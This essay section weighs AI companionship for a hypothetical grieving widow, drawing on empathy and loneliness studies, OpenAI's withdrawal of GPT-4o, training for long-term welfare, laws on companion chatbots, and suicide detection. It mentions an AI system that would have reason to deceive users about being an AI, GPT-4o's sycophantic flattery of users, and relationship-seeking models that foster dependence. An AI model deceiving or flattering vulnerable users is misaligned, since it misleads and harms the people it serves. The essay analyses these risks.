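In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments with 556 participants, who read replies to people describing good and bad experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than replies from humans, including trained crisis-line workers. This held even when participants knew which replies came from the AI.

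Matan Rubin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience of their own and received an AI-generated reply, which the researchers said came from either a human or an AI. Participants who thought a human had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. People looking for emotional engagement also consistently chose a human over an AI.

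The two results are compatible, because the first compares different texts and the second compares different labels on similar texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's wording scores 2 points more than a typical person's, and that believing a human wrote the reply adds 1 point. The AI's reply, honestly labelled, then beats the human's by 1 point, but it would score higher still if the reader thought a human wrote it. A system built only to make the widow feel better tonight would therefore have a reason to deceive her about who wrote the reply. Anthropic forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks.

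Ovsyannikova's participants also judged comfort addressed to someone else. A widow reading a reply to her own message may care less about its wording than about whether someone took the trouble to write it. The AI did well against typed human replies, but a friend can also bring dinner, remember her husband and sit with her in silence.

### Relief now and welfare later

Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants who used the companion daily for a week kept getting this relief.

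Longer studies are less encouraging. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in Britain. Some talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Three-quarters of those who got advice said they had followed it, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no better than the control group's. This somewhat supports the widow's refusal of advice, although the study wasn't about grief and doesn't show that the advice was bad.

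In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues report trials with more than 3,500 people in which they varied how relationship-seeking a model's behaviour was. Over a month, participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less and less but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Heavy use brought no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health. If the same is true of mourners, a widow's wish to keep talking to a chatbot is poor evidence that it is helping her.

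The trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together in 2025 gives the most direct evidence on heavy use. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues describe it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and assigned them at random to:

- text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice
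- personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialising less with other people. In every combination of voice and topic, those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and were more likely to use it in problematic ways. Voice at first seemed to protect people better than text, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less dependence than open-ended ones.

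The researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, so they can't say that heavy use made people lonely. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more, or both may be true. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness might have happened anyway. The results are especially hard to apply to a recent widow, because she has become lonelier for a reason unrelated to chatbots. If she talks to ChatGPT for two hours a day, that may be a symptom of her loss, a cause of her isolation or the part of her evening she enjoys most.

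OpenAI tries to detect unhealthy reliance on ChatGPT. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or some 1.2 million people, show signs of emotional dependence. The Decoder also reports that after an update, the share of answers about emotional dependence that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 50% to 97%. That share doesn't measure whether dependent users became less dependent or less unhappy.

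### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Many people had confided in GPT-4o and found its manner unusually warm, but it was sometimes too agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the model flatter users. The company admitted it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. The company said GPT-5 was a better model and that users would no longer have to choose from a long list. Many users reacted as though someone had died. One told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within about a day, Altman announced that paying users could have GPT-4o back. He later called it a mistake to remove models so suddenly when people depended on them.

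In *"Please, don't kill the only model that feels human"*, Huiqian Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some users had built their work around the model, and others regarded it as a companion. Lai found that users' lack of choice was a major reason private complaints became a collective protest about their rights.

In September, OpenAI began moving emotionally sensitive messages from GPT-4o to a model it considered safer, even when the user had deliberately selected GPT-4o. Some users objected that the company was treating them like children. This is the clearest case of paternalism in the affair, because OpenAI overrode a choice it had offered people, without asking them, mainly so that vulnerable users would get better answers. A widow writing about her husband could find the tone changing mid-conversation when she reached the most painful part.

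OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for the last time on 13 February 2026, the day before Valentine's Day, after two weeks' notice. Business customers could still use it inside their own custom chatbots until April. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, that newer models now offered its warmth, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. The share was low partly because people who didn't pay couldn't select GPT-4o, and it could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

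Judging by OpenAI's explanation, which was about simplicity and performance, users' welfare was hardly a motive in August 2025. By February 2026 the company had more reason to worry about GPT-4o. Several families had sued it, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. The Decoder reports that outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 answers had found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Concern for users therefore probably played some part, but so did lawsuits and the cost of maintaining an old model, and OpenAI didn't publicly give safety as its main reason.

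The Decoder also mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 in which OpenAI described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The paper predates all these decisions and doesn't show why the company made them, but it is harder to believe after reading it that OpenAI had always wanted to protect users from becoming too attached. The later *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

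OpenAI had mixed motives for its final withdrawal of GPT-4o, so the withdrawal was not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, though that doesn't settle whether it treated attached users well. Their preference for GPT-4o wasn't only a symptom of dependence. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Harsh Kumar and colleagues had experts compare popular advice from Reddit with advice from several models. The experts generally ranked the models higher, and they ranked GPT-4o above GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, so a widow who missed the older model may have been right that it was better company.

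### Training a model for long-term welfare

If a chatbot's replies can please a widow tonight but leave her worse off in a year, developers might train the model on how she is doing a year later. They would then have to decide when the model should go against what she says she wants.

*Positive Alignment* makes the case for intervening depend on who sets the goal. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, rejects paternalism but also denies that a system should satisfy even inappropriate preferences. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which a person authorises the system to hold her to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else chooses those goals for her. It also says that people who just want their instructions followed should have that option.

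This gives a clear answer in two cases. If a widow told her assistant in March that she didn't want to lose touch with her friends, and asked it to tell her if she did, it may remind her when she refuses a third invitation in May. If a widow has never said anything of the kind and doesn't want advice, the assistant has no authority to push her. The difficult case is a general goal chosen before the death, such as "help me live a full life", because her husband may have been most of what she meant by it.

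*Position* proposes that companies offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the model acts as a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The model would briefly explain any pushback. It could also watch for patterns over many conversations, including lost sleep, repeated requests for reassurance and growing dependence, and respond by slowing down or asking whether the user wanted a different mode.

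The paper answers the charge that this is disguised paternalism by arguing that users would choose the mode, could reverse their choice and would know what the mode was for. Each of these points is weaker for a mourner than for someone training for a marathon.

None of the three roles a user can choose suits a person who wants somebody to listen. A concierge acts, a collaborator works on a problem and a coach challenges. The designers could easily add a listener, but the omission shows how a menu can steer people, because a widow choosing from those three would have to treat her grief as a task. The paper acknowledges that defaults and labels can still steer users, and recommends that companies audit them. A widow may also be in no state to choose in the first month after the death. She could keep the setting she had before, but she might have picked the coach for help with her Spanish.

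She can leave coaching mode at any time, but if the coach persuades her in the second month to give away her husband's clothes, switching it off won't bring them back. The coaching may also change what she wants, so that she no longer wishes to switch it off. This is a much weaker version of the problem with CelestAI, and a friend's advice has the same effect. It would be sensible for the model to challenge her least about irreversible decisions that she can put off, unless she is rushing into one.

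To be transparent, the model is supposed to tie its reasons to goals the user has stated. This protects her from a hidden agenda, but if she hasn't asked for advice, giving her reasons is itself a way of advising her. The company could instead tell her, when she first turns the mode on, that the model might bring up her sleep or her friends, and let her rule those subjects out.

The training itself raises another difficulty. The paper suggests contacting consenting users days or weeks later and measuring such things as regret, progress towards their goals and satisfaction with life. As in the trials of grief counselling, a developer would need a comparison group, and the differences between one way of replying and another may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual level of significance, a trial needs about

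*n* = 15.7/*d*²

people in each group. If the effect were 0.13, as in one meta-analysis of grief counselling, it would need about 930 widows per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find them, but even then it would learn only which style of reply worked better on average. It wouldn't learn which of several hundred messages had helped. A thumbs-up tells the developer immediately which reply a user liked, and this is a large part of why developers train on such signals.

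Somebody would also have to choose the questions. A satisfaction scale might favour a model that helps widows stop thinking about their husbands, while a question about regret might favour one that lets them mourn. The company could ask each widow at the start what she hopes will be true in a year, then measure whether it is. On a preference theory, this would be a better guide to her welfare, but different widows' answers would be much harder to combine into a single training target.

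### Laws that require intervention and laws that forbid it

California, Illinois and China don't leave all these decisions to companies, but they regulate different things. China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026, but the table describes the draft its internet regulator published for comment in December 2025.

| | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators need a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to crisis services. Known minors get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Users who are harmed can sue. |
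| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (August 2025) | Nobody may offer or advertise therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. |
| China, draft rules (December 2025) | Providers must assess users' emotions and dependence and intervene if they find extreme emotion or addiction. Users get a reminder to pause after two hours. A human takes over if someone explicitly proposes suicide. Providers may not simulate the relatives of elderly users. |

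California's law would do little to help or restrict the widow. She is an adult, she knows she is talking to a machine and she hasn't mentioned suicide, so she may talk to the chatbot for as long as she likes. Mill could accept nearly all of what the law requires for adults, which is mostly information and an emergency plan.

Illinois restricts what sellers can offer, but a widow can still say what she likes to any chatbot she can find. A general assistant that doesn't claim to provide therapy can probably go on listening to her, although the law defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health. However, her therapist can't give her a supervised chatbot to talk to between sessions, even if they both want it. The law therefore leaves her freer to talk to a chatbot without a clinician involved than to one her clinician has chosen.

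The state's licensing department said the law would protect patients from unqualified products and also protect the jobs of mental health professionals. The second aim makes the law less paternalistic, but gives patients no reason to welcome it. The law could also keep useful treatments from patients along with useless ones, as a 2025 trial of 210 adults suggests. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot their team had built and supervised closely. Among users who had been depressed, symptoms of depression fell by about half in four weeks, much more than in a group on a waiting list. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and the trial wasn't about grief.

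The Chinese draft went furthest towards requiring intervention. It told providers to work out what users are feeling, which Illinois forbids therapists' software to do. The widow is likely to feel extreme emotion a month after her husband's death, so software that followed the draft literally might treat ordinary grief as a warning sign. The two-hour reminder is much milder, because she can dismiss it. The ban on simulating elderly people's relatives is harder to defend. It would protect some confused users from deception, but it would also stop a clear-headed woman of 75 from using a griefbot of her husband, although a woman of 40 could use one.

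### When a grieving user may be suicidal

The case for intervening is much stronger if the widow might kill herself. Dworkin used suicide as his example of a decision that justifies a waiting period, and on every theory of welfare a person may lose a great deal by dying during a crisis she would otherwise have survived. Ordinary grief is painful, but it leaves her time to change her mind about what help she wants.

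Anthropic wants Claude to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever an operator's instructions. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says he might kill himself. The approved reply acknowledges his pain, encourages him to contact someone he trusts and tells him how to reach a crisis line. OpenAI rejects a reply that only gives him the number, one that tells him there is much to live for and one that changes the subject.

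A bereaved woman who says "I just want to be with him" may be expressing a plan or only how much she misses her husband. The model can ask her directly whether she is thinking of ending her life. In 2014, Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts, although many people fear that asking will plant the idea. Asking also respects her request, since she refused advice but not questions.

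How much a system should do without asking depends on how often it is wrong. According to The Decoder, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users it would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 999, or more than seven for each person in danger. (The ratio would be better among new widows, if more of them are at risk.)

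Showing a crisis line number to seven people who don't need it does little harm, and is worth it to reach one who does. Sending the police to seven grieving women's homes would do much more harm, and some of them would never confide in anyone again. So the system should first ask whether she is thinking of suicide and give her the number, and involve other people without her agreement only if there are clear signs of immediate danger. If she says she isn't and nothing else suggests that she is, the system can go back to letting her talk about her husband.
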